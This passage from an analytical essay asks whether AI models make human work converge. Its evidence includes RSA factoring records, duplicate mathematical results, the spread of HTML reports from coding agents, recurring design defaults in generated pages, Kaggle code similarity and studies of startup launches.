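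Their advance was in engineering. Both men took CADO-NFS, open-source software that ran the method on ordinary processors, and adapted it to GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) reports that Devin agents helped Lu write and tune the GPU code and organise the computation. His main computation took about two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, which would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. Lu estimated that he had made the sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known approach. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

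It is unclear whether the second record was independent of the first, because Weis's page gives the date he finished but not when he began or why. If his ten-day run ended on 19 September, it began around the 9th, six days after Lu's announcement. By then the news was hard to miss for anyone interested in cryptography. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that Lu's post caused worldwide excitement.

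The choice of number also suggests that Weis knew. Until 3 September, RSA-260 was the smallest number on the list that nobody had publicly factored, which made it the easiest way to set a record. Weis skipped it and chose RSA-896. An engineer with thousands of idle GPUs might have chosen a larger number anyway, but skipping RSA-260 makes most sense if somebody had just factored it.

Weis is less likely to have copied Lu's method. At first Lu said only that he had used "good old paper and pencil", presumably as a joke, and Scientific American reported that he had seemingly used no AI. Lu published his technical account on 9 September, about when Weis's run must have started. So Weis and Claude probably had most of their GPU software ready before they could read how Lu built his, unless they got details privately. They may have begun weeks earlier, or started when they heard the news and worked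 very fast. Most likely, Lu's record influenced Weis's timing and target, but Weis and Claude did the engineering separately.

There is no sign that either agent proposed the project. In 2019, Lu had found a factor of a very large Mersenne number, another popular target for enthusiasts of this sort of computation. The RSA list gave everyone the same goals. CADO-NFS was an obvious starting point, since the team behind the 2020 record had used it. The idea of moving to GPUs was also already around, since *cuda-mpqs*, a Paderborn University program that runs a different factoring method entirely on GPUs, was online by July.

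The coding agents may not have been the only new capability. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American that he would have expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, and called it "certainly feasible". Most people lacked a large supply of computers and a reason to spend months adapting the software. Lu and Weis both worked for AI companies with GPUs to spare. The agents probably helped a great deal by reducing the engineering work, but an enthusiast with the same agent and no spare GPUs would have faced a bill of several hundred thousand dollars.

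Lu went on to factor RSA-270, an 895-bit number, in November, according to the table of records on *Is RSA broken?*. This was not a third AI-assisted factoring record in three months, because RSA-270 is one bit shorter than Weis's number. It was also Lu's second success, not the work of another person. Strictly speaking, even the first two results are not a multiple discovery, because Lu and Weis factored different numbers.

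### The same flaw or theorem twice

Software flaws and theorems are clearer cases, because two people can find exactly the same one. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, software that runs on servers beneath the operating system. An unreleased Anthropic model and Google both found it. Because the flaw was 18 years old, the second discovery looks like more than coincidence. But it is evidence of a shared new capability only if Google also used a model and found the flaw at around the same time.

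The two cryptography proofs of July 2026, which both groups credited to the same new model, are a better example. But the groups' efforts were not independent in the way the Poisson formula requires, because members of both had recently heard the question in a talk at the same institute. The talk increased the number of people trying and the model increased each person's chance of success, both of which raise μ.

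A public list of problems can do the same for many more people than a talk. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which there are more than a thousand. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, and somebody had only now found the old proof or proved the result again. Bloom then added a comment section under each problem. Anyone who wants to try a new model on serious mathematics can start there, and many will pick from the same list in the weeks after a release.

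In 2026 an amateur named Price used ChatGPT to solve one of these problems, which had been open for about 60 years. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another evenly, such as 4, 6 and 9. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Terence Tao said that the mathematicians who had worked on it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem was perhaps easier than people had expected.

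That makes it a good candidate for a multiple. If a problem is hard only because people always start in the wrong place, a model that starts elsewhere could solve it for anyone who asks. After Price's result became public, people on a discussion forum gave models the same problem. Some reported getting proofs by different arguments, including from DeepSeek, another company's model. These tests were informal, and the people running them already knew that a solution existed, so they don't count as independent discoveries. But they suggest that Price was the first to ask successfully and that others would soon have done the same.

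A research system built on Google's Gemini provides more direct evidence of duplication. Its developers ran it on open problems from Bloom's site, and other people independently reached at least four of the same results after the developers first evaluated the system's answers but before they published them. In two of the four, the system had produced a correct proof that turned out to be in the literature already. In the other two, it had found that the problem had already been solved. None of the four was therefore a new theorem, and the other people may not all have used a model. But four overlaps in so short a time, on problems listed as open for years, are hard to explain without a common cause, and new models are the obvious one.

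Nobody knows how often this happens, because the count is biased in both directions. Some duplicates are missed because people who see a solution on the site may never mention that they had nearly finished their own. But duplicates are also unusually easy to notice there, because every problem has a number and a public page. Two hobbyists who build the same gadget in the same month have no such page and may never learn of each other.

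## Output formats: the move from Markdown to HTML reports

Ronacher's second example, the switch from Markdown to HTML for reports written by models, is easier to trace than his CarPlay project because the people involved wrote about it publicly. Markdown formats text with ordinary characters, such as a hash sign before a heading or asterisks around a bold word. HTML, the language of web pages, also allows drawings, colours and working buttons.

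Markdown suits a model's answers because people can read it even when a program doesn't format it, and it takes few tokens. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Using Claude Code*, recalls that he began asking for Markdown in the days of GPT-4, when the model could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time. If a report took 1,500 tokens in Markdown and three times as many in HTML, the HTML version would have filled more than half of GPT-4's limit, which also had to hold the question and any earlier conversation. The same version would fill less than half a percent of the million tokens that Claude Opus 4.7 can handle.

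Willison still asked for most things in Markdown in May 2026, long after the limit had stopped mattering. His account explains one user's habit, but not why models answer in Markdown when nobody mentions a format.

### From a talk to a built-in feature

Models were writing web pages well before 2026. Anthropic released Artifacts alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. On 9 July, Willison (2024) described the feature in *Claude* as a way to have the model make interactive tools in HTML and JavaScript. His own examples were a tool for trying out box shadows and a page demonstrating a design framework, not reports on an agent's work.

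Lucas Meijer's suggestion was public by 15 April 2026, when Walker (2026), in *A love letter to Pi*, linked to Meijer's talk of the same name. Pi is a small coding agent that Ronacher had used for his CarPlay conversation. Ronacher (2026) wrote in *Pi* in January that he used it almost exclusively. Walker likes working in a text terminal and was annoyed to find Meijer's case for web pages convincing. Meijer requires agents to prove that their work is sound in an HTML report with video, images, charts and measurements, which gives someone managing 15 agents something pleasant to read.

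On 8 May, Thariq Shihipar (2026), who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, posted an article on X, *Using Claude Code*, that urged people to ask Claude for HTML instead of Markdown. A companion gallery, *The unreasonable effectiveness of HTML*, has twenty pages that an agent made, in nine groups. Only two are in the group for reports. The others include annotated code changes, a slide deck and small editors made for a single task, so Shihipar was recommending HTML for much more than reports.

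Meijer's suggestion therefore came at least 23 days before Shihipar's article. But Shihipar wrote that he increasingly saw colleagues on the Claude Code team using HTML, and he linked to his earlier post about "playgrounds", pages with controls for adjusting a design. That post dates from late January, according to its ID number on X, which encodes the time of posting. Both men may have had the habit for some time before they promoted it. Shihipar doesn't mention Meijer, so there is no sign that he got the idea from the talk.

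The article spread quickly. Willison wrote about it the same day and said it had made him reconsider his habit. He then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for an HTML explanation of some code that exploits a flaw in Linux, and thought the result was pretty good. A day later, *HTML Output for AI Agents* (Bob, 2026) took up the idea for another agent project, gptme. In June, InfoQ's *Anthropic Lead* reported widespread discussion on Hacker News, Reddit and Medium. *How I AI*, from Lenny's Newsletter, had Shihipar as a guest under the headline "HTML is the new Markdown".

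Anthropic built the format into its coding agent on 18 June, according to a company post quoted by TestingCatalog. Anthropic explains in *Claude Code now supports artifacts* that Claude Code could turn a session's work into a web page and update it as the work continued. At first, only Team and Enterprise customers had the feature. By November, it was also available on individual paid plans, and Anthropic told users that Claude might publish a page without being asked.

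Ronacher, who had thought Meijer's idea fairly unique, wrote in September that he first saw it "a few months ago". That could have been around the time of the talk, when few people had written about it, or after 8 May, when programmers were already arguing about it on several sites.

### Arguments for and against HTML

Shihipar mainly argues that people don't read long Markdown files. He tends not to finish one of more than a hundred lines, and he can't get anyone else in his organisation to read one. An HTML page can use tabs, diagrams and colour to make the same material easier to take in, and he can send colleagues a link to it. It can also have controls that let the reader make changes, and a button that copies those changes into a new prompt. He rarely edits these files by hand any more, so one of Markdown's biggest advantages no longer matters to him.

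Another of his reasons was that he had stopped reading plans closely and had begun to fear that he would have to let Claude make its own decisions. If a better format gets people to read a plan before the agent carries it out, they may notice that the agent has picked a database for them and ask for a different one. People would then have similar-looking plans but might build less similar software, although nobody has tested this.

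In a thread on *Using Claude Code* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter's main concern was editing. They valued being able to change a specification directly, which is much harder in HTML. Another gave the example of a page that shows four items as cards of different colours. Adding a fifth means copying a block of code and picking a colour, while Markdown would need only a new line of text. A third keeps a Markdown file as the working version and has the model make a fancier HTML copy.

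Shihipar concedes some of the other objections. HTML takes two to four times as long to generate, and programmers find it hard to compare two versions of a file because so much of the code concerns layout. InfoQ reports that critics also worried about cost and the security risks of opening unsafe pages.

In its July guide to choosing between Markdown and HTML, the Plannotator project recommends Markdown by default for documents that people read in order and edit. It reserves HTML for material that layout or interaction makes much easier to understand, and warns that a polished page can be "more persuasive than accurate". So even in July, people who had thought about which format to use disagreed.

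### What the dates can explain

**Trained skill.** Models' skill at writing HTML made the change possible, but it doesn't easily explain why the change came in spring 2026, because Claude had been making interactive pages for almost two years by then. Willison's experiment with GPT-5.5 showed that the skill wasn't specific to Claude. *Effective Use of HTML with Agents*, a follow-up to Shihipar's article from the same month, found that Claude and OpenAI's models both wrote HTML well on request, though in very different styles.

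Bob's case shows how such a skill can go unused. gptme's web interface could already display HTML pages, but the agent had no cue to make them. Similarly, GPT-3 users needed someone to tell them to ask for step-by-step reasoning.

Models may also have improved gradually until their pages became worth reading, and the dates can't rule that out. Ronacher suspects extra training and gives Artifacts as an example, but Artifacts is a product feature. A company can make a model produce web pages by giving it a tool and instructions, without further training.

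The article is evidence that HTML was not yet Claude's default. Shihipar told readers to ask Claude to "make a HTML file", which he would have had little reason to do if Claude already did so unprompted. Meijer's recommendation was also an instruction for users to give their agents.

Promotion and copying are the best-supported explanation for the surge of interest in May. Willison and Bob both credited Shihipar's article, while Walker and Ronacher credited Meijer. Shihipar's job probably helped, since people would expect someone on the Claude Code team to know how to use the tool. But promotion by an Anthropic employee can explain Meijer's talk only if Meijer had seen the earlier playgrounds post or something like it.

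These four are a biased sample, because people who write about an idea they have read usually link to the source. Someone whose agent offered an HTML report in a private session has no post to link to and may not think the offer worth mentioning. At least one person who shared Shihipar's article had already been asking Claude for HTML only, and didn't say where the habit came from.

Several people were looking for something better at about the same time because agents were doing longer tasks and writing more about them, a problem that anyone who used agents heavily would have met. On 10 February, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built*, released two tools to help agents show their supervisors what they had made. Meijer wanted his agents to prove their work, and Shihipar wanted plans that people would read.

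But not everyone with this problem arrived at HTML on their own. Willison had written about HTML tools in December and about agents demonstrating their work in February, yet he was still asking for most things in Markdown when he read Shihipar's article. If someone with that much experience needed another person's suggestion, the solution was less obvious than it may look now.

Need and copying are hard to separate as reasons for switching to HTML after 8 May, because people copy a solution more readily when they have the problem it solves. It is also unclear whether Meijer and Shihipar thought of HTML by themselves or asked for more of it after seeing a model produce a useful page. There is no evidence of this in their public posts, but there might be some in their saved sessions.

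Artifacts, a built-in feature of Claude Code, came too late to explain the talk or the article. The feature may instead have grown out of a habit among Anthropic's staff. It has since made it easy for users to get HTML without having heard of Meijer or Shihipar. Users have also made HTML a default themselves. InfoQ mentions a free add-on by Greg Dogum that switches an agent to HTML when the task seems to suit it, although Shihipar had said he was a little afraid that people would turn his advice into something like that.

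Nobody has published a count of users who have adopted HTML reports. Ronacher's remark that HTML is now the default "for many" is an impression. Votes and comments on the article measure interest in its argument, not adoption, and many commenters disagreed.

Counting HTML files on GitHub would not reliably measure the move to HTML reports. Claude Code writes these pages to a temporary folder outside the project unless the user names a location, and published pages are private until their owners share them. Anthropic could count the pages, but it would have to separate those users requested from those Claude made unasked, and exclude some that aren't HTML reports, since Claude can write an artifact's source in Markdown.

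### The look of generated web pages

A Markdown file usually leaves fonts and colours to the program that displays it. When a model writes HTML, it sets them unless the user does. Moving to HTML therefore leaves many more design choices to models, and their defaults in web design were already well known.

*Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025), a guide Anthropic published in October 2025, explains how to get more distinctive web pages from Claude. Without guidance, Claude often made simple pages in white and purple. The guide includes a prompt telling Claude to avoid purple gradients on white and Inter, a very common font. It also warns that Claude still tends to settle on the same alternatives, such as the font Space Grotesk. Anthropic calls the underlying problem "distributional convergence", according to a summary by Berkowitz (2025), *How Claude's Skills Transform AI-Generated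 Frontend Design*, meaning that a model with no other direction stays close to what is typical.

Anthropic has since put similar warnings into its products. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes a list of overused features from the instructions behind Claude Design, a tool Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic also publishes *Frontend Design*, a skill (a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work). A copy from June describes three looks that recur in generated pages whatever their subject, and Anthropic had extended the list by September.

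| Guidance | What it treats as overused |
|---|---|
| October 2025 guide | Inter, Roboto and Arial; purple gradients on white; Space Grotesk as the usual replacement |
| Claude Design, April 2026 | Gradient backgrounds; rounded boxes with a coloured left edge; Inter, Roboto, Arial and Fraunces |
| Skill, June 2026 | Cream background with serif headlines and terracotta; near-black with one bright colour; newspaper-style columns |
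| Skill, September 2026 | The three June looks, plus identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows, and small capitalised labels above every heading |

Anthropic had itself recommended some of the new defaults. A separate font prompt in the October guide suggests Fraunces for an editorial look and Space Grotesk for a code-like one. The same guide calls Space Grotesk a common choice, and about six months later Fraunces was on Claude Design's list of overused fonts. This doesn't prove that the advice caused the overuse, since Claude may have favoured Fraunces anyway. But if many people give a model the same short list of distinctive fonts, those fonts will soon stop being distinctive. Requests for an unusual fruit similarly replaced the ordinary defaults with durian and rambutan.

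The plugin version of the skill, also called *Frontend Design*, has 1,134,112 installs and activates automatically when someone asks Claude to build a web interface. That figure covers all kinds of web design, so it doesn't show how many people use HTML reports. The newer instructions may avoid part of the problem because they require Claude to base each design on the subject and its materials, which differ from user to user. Claude is also supposed to check whether it would have produced the same plan for any similar page, and revise it if so.

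The terracotta in these pages is often close to the accent colour that Anthropic uses for Claude. The September instructions describe this resemblance as a tell. User needs don't easily explain such a close match, though fashion may explain the use of warm colours in general. Claude could have picked up the colour in training or from instructions in Anthropic's products, and the skill doesn't indicate which.

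Anthropic gives no figures for how common these looks are. Its admission is more believable because the company has a reason to play down its model's weaknesses, but it also offers the plugin as the remedy.

In *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*, Krebs tried to measure the look on pages from Show HN, the part of Hacker News where people present things they have made. He asked designers what they considered signs of AI design and turned their answers into 16 patterns, including coloured card borders, a badge above the main headline and the font Inter. A program then loaded about 1,000 recent pages in a browser and checked each page's code for the patterns. *Show HN submissions tripled and are now mostly vibe-coded* (hubraumhugo, 2026), posted on 22 April, reported an earlier run that covered 500 sites and 15 patterns.

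Using fixed rules was a good choice, because a language model judging screenshots might have introduced its own bias about what AI design looks like. Krebs checked some results by hand and estimated false positives at 5% to 10%. If each of the 16 checks were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a page with none of the patterns would trigger at least one check 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶) and five or more about 0.1% of the time. Krebs was therefore right to group pages by how many patterns they had and to treat a single pattern as weak evidence.

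The measurement can't show that models made the pages, or that pages have become more alike. The designers chose patterns they already associated with AI, but people use Inter and gradients too. Krebs did not run the checks on pages from before language models, and he says everything used to look like Bootstrap, a popular kit of ready-made page parts. One of his 16 patterns is shadcn/ui, the kit that most of the tested Claude models chose for buttons and forms, so some of the shared look may come from agents installing the same package.

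## What has converged in finished work

Krebs's survey of web design included no pages from before language models for comparison. Burtch could make that comparison for code, because people who enter machine-learning contests on Kaggle have often published their programs there for years. He analysed 61,565 Python submissions by 28,926 people to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. He left out practice contests without prizes and entries made with Kaggle's function for copying someone else's program.

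### The number 42

Machine-learning programs use random numbers, for example to decide which data to train on and which to keep for testing. Programmers can set a seed, the number the random-number generator starts from, so that other people who run the program get the same result. Almost any whole number will work, but many programmers use 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

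When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, about 42% of the Kaggle submissions that set a seed used the value 42 at least once. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The chance that two such submissions chosen at random would both use 42 therefore rose from about 18% to 84%. In a broad sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub, the share using 42 passed 70% in early 2026.

The habit was already spreading by 0.31 percentage points a month before ChatGPT. Burtch writes that the rate then rose to 0.92 points, but in his regression results 0.92 is the increase in the rate, which would make the new rate about 1.23. The higher rate fits the data better. Starting from 42.5%, the share would reach 94% after 42 months at 1.23 points a month, but only 81% at 0.92.

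The models probably strengthened an existing habit of using 42, but it is less clear how much of this rise they caused. Burtch trained a program to recognise comments (notes in the code for human readers) that a language model had written. After he allowed for differences between contestants and between contests, a submission with the highest possible score for AI-written comments was 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than one with the lowest. The overall share rose by about 50 points. His method misses people who delete or rewrite a model's comments, so it probably understates the effect. But contestants also read each other's published code and can pick up 42 there.

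### Wording and approach

A seed is only one small, arbitrary choice, so Burtch also compared the rest of the code. After removing the comments and hiding the seeds, Burtch used two measures of how much the submissions differed.

One measure, called TF-IDF, counts the words and symbols in a program, alone and in adjacent pairs, and gives more weight to those that few other programs contain. It captures wording. The other uses embeddings from Voyage code-3, a model trained to find code that does a particular job, and is meant to capture a program's approach. Burtch checked both on 25 artificial programs that combined five machine-learning methods with five ways of naming variables. The average distances were:

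| Pair of programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The two measures clearly respond to different things, although real submissions differ in many more ways than these programs did.

Burtch then took each contestant's last entry before the deadline and averaged the distances between all pairs in the same contest. He didn't compare entries across contests, because a change in the contests' subjects could then have looked like a change in how people write code. To see whether the averages changed after ChatGPT came out, he fitted this equation:

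distance = β₀ + β₁t + β₂P + β₃(t × P)

t is the number of months since ChatGPT's release, and P is 0 before the release and 1 after it. β₁ is the monthly trend before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

The distance in wording was flat before the release. Afterwards it fell by 0.0017 a month from a starting distance of about 0.79, a total drop of about 0.07 by mid-2026. The distance in approach showed no statistically significant change.

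That result doesn't rule out convergence in approach. The estimated change in trend was −0.0007 a month (95% confidence interval −0.0021 to 0.0006), so approaches could have converged as fast as wording did. The comparison between contests also showed a small sign of convergence in approach. Where the share of submissions with AI-written comments was 10 percentage points higher, distance was 0.017 lower in wording and 0.009 lower in approach.

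Burtch's other results suggest the opposite. He calculated an effective rank for each contest, which uses the effective number formula to count the separate directions in which submissions vary. Relative to its earlier trend, the effective rank for wording fell by 0.16 a month from about 33, while the rank for approach, if anything, rose slightly. When he replaced Voyage's embeddings with another company's, the change in the distance between approaches was close to zero. Approaches probably converged less than wording, and may not have converged at all.

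A change that began around November 2022 could have causes other than AI. Newcomers who relied on chatbots might also have lowered the average distance while experienced contestants worked as before. Burtch therefore repeated the analysis with people who had entered a contest before ChatGPT came out, and compared each person's later entries with their own earlier ones. By the first half of 2026, their code was 0.032 closer to other people's in wording, but only 0.002 closer in approach. Direct copying doesn't explain the change either, because near-identical submissions from different people made up only 5.1% of the total and became rarer after ChatGPT came out.

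### Specified and delegated choices

The code converged most in its routine parts. Variable names and the commands for loading, rearranging and plotting data grew more alike, but the commands that call machine-learning algorithms did not. Submissions that were already conventional moved closer together, while the most unusual ones stayed about as unusual as before.

Burtch attributes this to what people tell the model. A contestant may ask for a particular algorithm but say nothing about the seed or how to load the file. The choices people specify stay varied because people differ, while the choices they leave to the model converge on its defaults. This fits the experiments with coding agents, which often used the same tool when the request didn't name one.

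However, Burtch had only the finished code, not the prompts, so he had to infer which choices people had specified. The contest scores could also produce the same pattern, because contestants can win a prize with a better algorithm but gain nothing from an unusual variable name. Even those who let a model choose the algorithm would have a reason to try something else after a poor score. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the prompts, or similar code from people who were not competing.

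Kaggle is also an unusual place to look for convergence. Everyone gets the same task and can read other people's solutions, which should make their work more alike. But contestants are competing, which rewards approaches that differ from everyone else's. Burtch expects approaches to converge more in routine work, where people have little reason to be original. A developer who wants a bug fixed and doesn't care how will leave the method to the model. Ronacher delegated more than most contestants would when he asked a model what he could do with his dongle.

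Similar work can also fail in similar ways. During a contest, Kaggle scores submissions on part of the test data, then uses the rest for the final ranking. Across 129 contests, final scores fell further below the earlier ones when the published submissions were more alike. Severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform contests as in the others. This doesn't show that AI made results worse, because uniformity varied mostly with the contests' tasks rather than over time.

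### Style and meaning in prose

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in ordinary writing. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. Burtch summarises its field evidence as a general decline in the variety of writing styles since ChatGPT's release.

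The researchers also had three models (Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B) rewrite thousands of texts by people. According to Springer Nature's press release, this reduced the variation in the complexity of the writing by 21% to 50%. It also removed some clues about the authors, so computer models that guess personal characteristics from writing were on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts. In 87% of cases, though, the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original.

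These scores compare each text with its own original, so they don't directly measure whether different people's texts became more alike in meaning. If they are cosine similarities, two texts that had a similarity of 0.81 before rewriting could become identical while each still scored 0.95 against its original (2 × 0.95² − 1 = 0.805). That is unlikely to happen often with thousands of texts on different subjects, so the rewriting probably left most of the variety in meaning intact.

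But the people in this test had already decided what to write about, and a model that polishes a finished text has little opportunity to change its subject. The result supports Burtch's distinction, since people specified the content and the models chose the wording. It also matches the metaphor experiment, in which people's ideas stayed varied when GPT-4o only helped to explain them. It has little bearing on people who ask a model what to write or build.

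### Product launches

The largest body of evidence on what people choose to build comes from Product Hunt, a website where people announce new apps and other digital products. No one assigns them these projects. Two analyses of the launches seem to contradict each other.

Cheng and Gao (2026) analysed 291,314 launches in *Does generative AI make startup ideas alike?*. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of more than a hundred studies, they found that ideas became more similar after ChatGPT's release and the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%. The change was larger in categories where AI could more easily help people generate ideas, as one would expect if models were suggesting the ideas.

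The number of distinctive launches can rise even as their share falls. If total launches double from 100 to 200 and the distinctive share falls from 25% to 16%, the number of distinctive launches still rises from 25 to 32. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) reports that total launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023 and were approaching twice their earlier level by 2025. There may therefore be more unusual products than before, along with many more ordinary ones.

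Kim and colleagues studied 160,143 product launches and found that products had become more distinctive, especially those made by one person. They measured distinctiveness using tags, which label the type of product. A product's score is −ln(n), where n is the number of products launched that day with the same combination of tags. A product with a unique combination scores 0, and two products that share a combination each score −0.69. After ChatGPT's release, the average score rose by 0.036 more for solo makers than for teams. This difference is small, roughly equivalent to one in twenty solo products going from sharing a combination with one other product to having a unique one.

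Tags are a rough guide to ideas. A maker who adds an AI label to an ordinary to-do list may get a rare combination of tags without having had an unusual idea. Kim and colleagues also compared only products launched on the same day, so two identical apps launched a day apart could both count as distinctive. In 2023, 41,169 products were launched, or about 113 a day. Lu and colleagues' summary doesn't explain how Cheng and Gao defined a distinctive launch. If Cheng and Gao compared product descriptions over a longer period, they could have found many similarities that the tags missed.

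Kim and colleagues' main data run from April 2020 to July 2025. They report just over 315,000 launches in total since the site opened in 2013. Cheng and Gao's 291,314 launches must therefore cover most of the site's history or extend well beyond July 2025, so their 25% may partly reflect years outside Kim and colleagues' main data.

By 2025, the number of solo launches had grown by nearly 90% more than the number of team launches. Solo makers' share grew most in categories that teams had once dominated, such as business software and financial technology. Moving into those categories would have made the tags on solo makers' products more varied even if each product was ordinary. Many of the newcomers may also differ from earlier makers. In *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Digital Ventures*, Cao and Bhatia (2025) expected AI to improve a venture's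 viability more when its founders lacked managerial expertise. Unlike Burtch, who followed experienced contestants, Kim and colleagues did not follow the same people over time, so they can't separate a change in people's ideas from a change in who takes part.

The share of solo products with no update within a year of launch rose from 95.1% to 97%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign of quick, low-commitment experiments, which may explain why solo makers try more unusual combinations. These experiments rarely reached the top of the site's rankings, and teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%.

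In their conclusion, Kim and colleagues write that the gains in distinctiveness fade over time. But their estimate of the gap between solo makers and teams rose from 0.028 in 2023 to 0.037 in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Both groups' scores could have fallen together without changing the gap, but showing that would need separate evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest that makers who use similar AI tools may be moving towards similar products, but they did not test this explanation.

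Both studies can therefore be right. More people may be launching similar products while solo makers use a slightly wider range of tags. Cheng and Gao's result seems closer to Ronacher's question, but its usefulness depends on how they define distinctiveness, which the summary doesn't include.

### AI as the product

If launches have become more alike, it may be because many makers chose to sell AI while it was new and in demand, even if they didn't get their ideas from a model. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that industries more exposed to generative AI saw 20% more startups than less exposed ones, and that a growing share of these startups offered AI products and services. People who each build a chatbot for their own trade will launch similar products whether or not they asked a model what to build. Cheng and Gao's stronger result in some categories doesn't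 settle the cause, because the categories where AI can help with ideas may also be the ones where AI products are easiest to make.

A similar problem affects FundingWatcher's *YC batches got twice as likely to repeat an earlier YC company* (2026). Y Combinator (YC) invests in startups in groups called batches. FundingWatcher had a language model describe each of 6,142 YC companies in a standard form and compared the descriptions' embeddings. In the average batch from 2013 to 2019, 18.3% of companies closely matched at least one of 500 randomly chosen earlier companies. That share was 46.5% in the Summer 2025 batch but fell to 34.7% a year later.

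The fixed sample of 500 was important because comparing against more companies produces more matches. When FundingWatcher compared the Summer 2025 batch with all 5,184 earlier companies, about ten times as many, 89.1% had a match. A study of Product Hunt that compared each launch with all earlier ones would need the same correction. Otherwise, products would seem to become less original simply because there were more earlier launches to match.

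The timing doesn't fit ChatGPT as the only cause. The share of matches began to rise with the Winter 2020 batch and had reached 27.4% by Summer 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Winter 2023 was the first batch above 30%, but many of its founders had probably chosen an idea before the release.

FundingWatcher also used the companies' current websites, so it may have measured what they became rather than what they set out to build. One of its closest matches pairs a tailoring service from 2017 with an AI photography company from 2023, because neither website still describes the business that Y Combinator funded. In Spring 2026, 46 of the 195 companies belonged to a single chain of similar startups selling AI agents and automation. Since Y Combinator decides which startups get in, that could reflect what investors wanted to fund as much as what models suggested to founders.

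### The same game from unrelated users

A case much like Ronacher's appears in a log from Gamers Home, a service whose AI system turns a short description of a game into a detailed production plan. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, examined about 213 projects created there between April 2025 and July 2026. Several unrelated users had planned the same "3D Time-Manipulation Adventure Game". Others had created nearly identical prototypes about cosy gardening and trading within a few weeks of each other.

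Madanamootoo and Alla offer two harmless explanations. During this period the platform held a game jam, where people make games on a shared theme, and it encourages new users to start from templates. Class assignments could also be the cause, because 900 students are enrolled on the platform. A shared template or assignment would easily explain why several people used exactly the same description. Users also provide the description that the service starts from, so its model may not have suggested the idea. Some users could have got the idea from another chatbot, but the researchers excluded conversations from their analysis to protect users' privacy.

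There is no reported count of how many people planned the same game. The roughly 213 projects had about 189 different titles, so at most 24 or so reused an earlier title exactly, and some of those were people recreating their own projects. About 27% of the projects came from staff, demonstration or test accounts. The remaining 155 or so, from outside users, form nearly 12,000 possible pairs. Even if any two projects had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, about a dozen pairs would match on average. A few repeats in a log of this size are therefore weak evidence of convergence.

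Madanamootoo co-founded Gamers Home, and so has an interest in showing that AI helps more people make games. This finding is more believable because it goes against that interest, suggesting that those people may all be making the same games. The researchers treat it as an open question and propose comparing every project in the full log, which is about three times as large. That comparison would still measure only plans, because they had not confirmed that any of the planned games they studied in detail had been released.

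### How the evidence differs by level

The evidence that finished work has converged is strongest for format and style. Code on Kaggle has become more alike in wording, even among people who were competing before ChatGPT, and models make prose more uniform when they rewrite it. How much models contributed is less certain, especially for the random seed 42, which was already popular.

There is also fairly good evidence that choices of tools have converged. In Burtch's breakdown of the code, library names showed no clear trend before ChatGPT's release, but afterward they converged at least as fast as variable names did. Unlike the experiments with coding agents, this evidence comes from programs people chose to publish. But Kaggle covers one kind of programming with a fairly standard set of libraries, so the result may not apply to databases, payment services or web hosting.

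There is little evidence that approaches have converged. Of the studies here, only the Kaggle study measured approach directly in finished work, and it found no clear change among people who had good reasons to try something different. A similar study of ordinary company software could have a different result, since developers there may leave more of the method to an agent.

The evidence on whether people are choosing more similar projects is mixed. Cheng and Gao's result suggests that products have become more alike, while Kim and colleagues, using tags, found a small change in the opposite direction. Neither result shows where the makers got their ideas. A better study would record what people asked a model before they started, and compare their projects with those of people who had the same building tools but had not asked a model for ideas.

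## How to tell an original idea from one the model would have given anyone

Product launches, contest code and game plans show what people made, but not where they got the idea, and collecting more of them would not solve this. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Charles Manski (1993) examined what a researcher can learn about influence within a group from its members' behaviour alone. People in a group may act alike because they influence each other, because they are similar, or because something affects them all, and their behaviour can look the same in all three cases.

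Manski named this the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to seeing a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell, however often they watched, whether the image caused the person's movement, the person caused the image's, or both were responding to something else.

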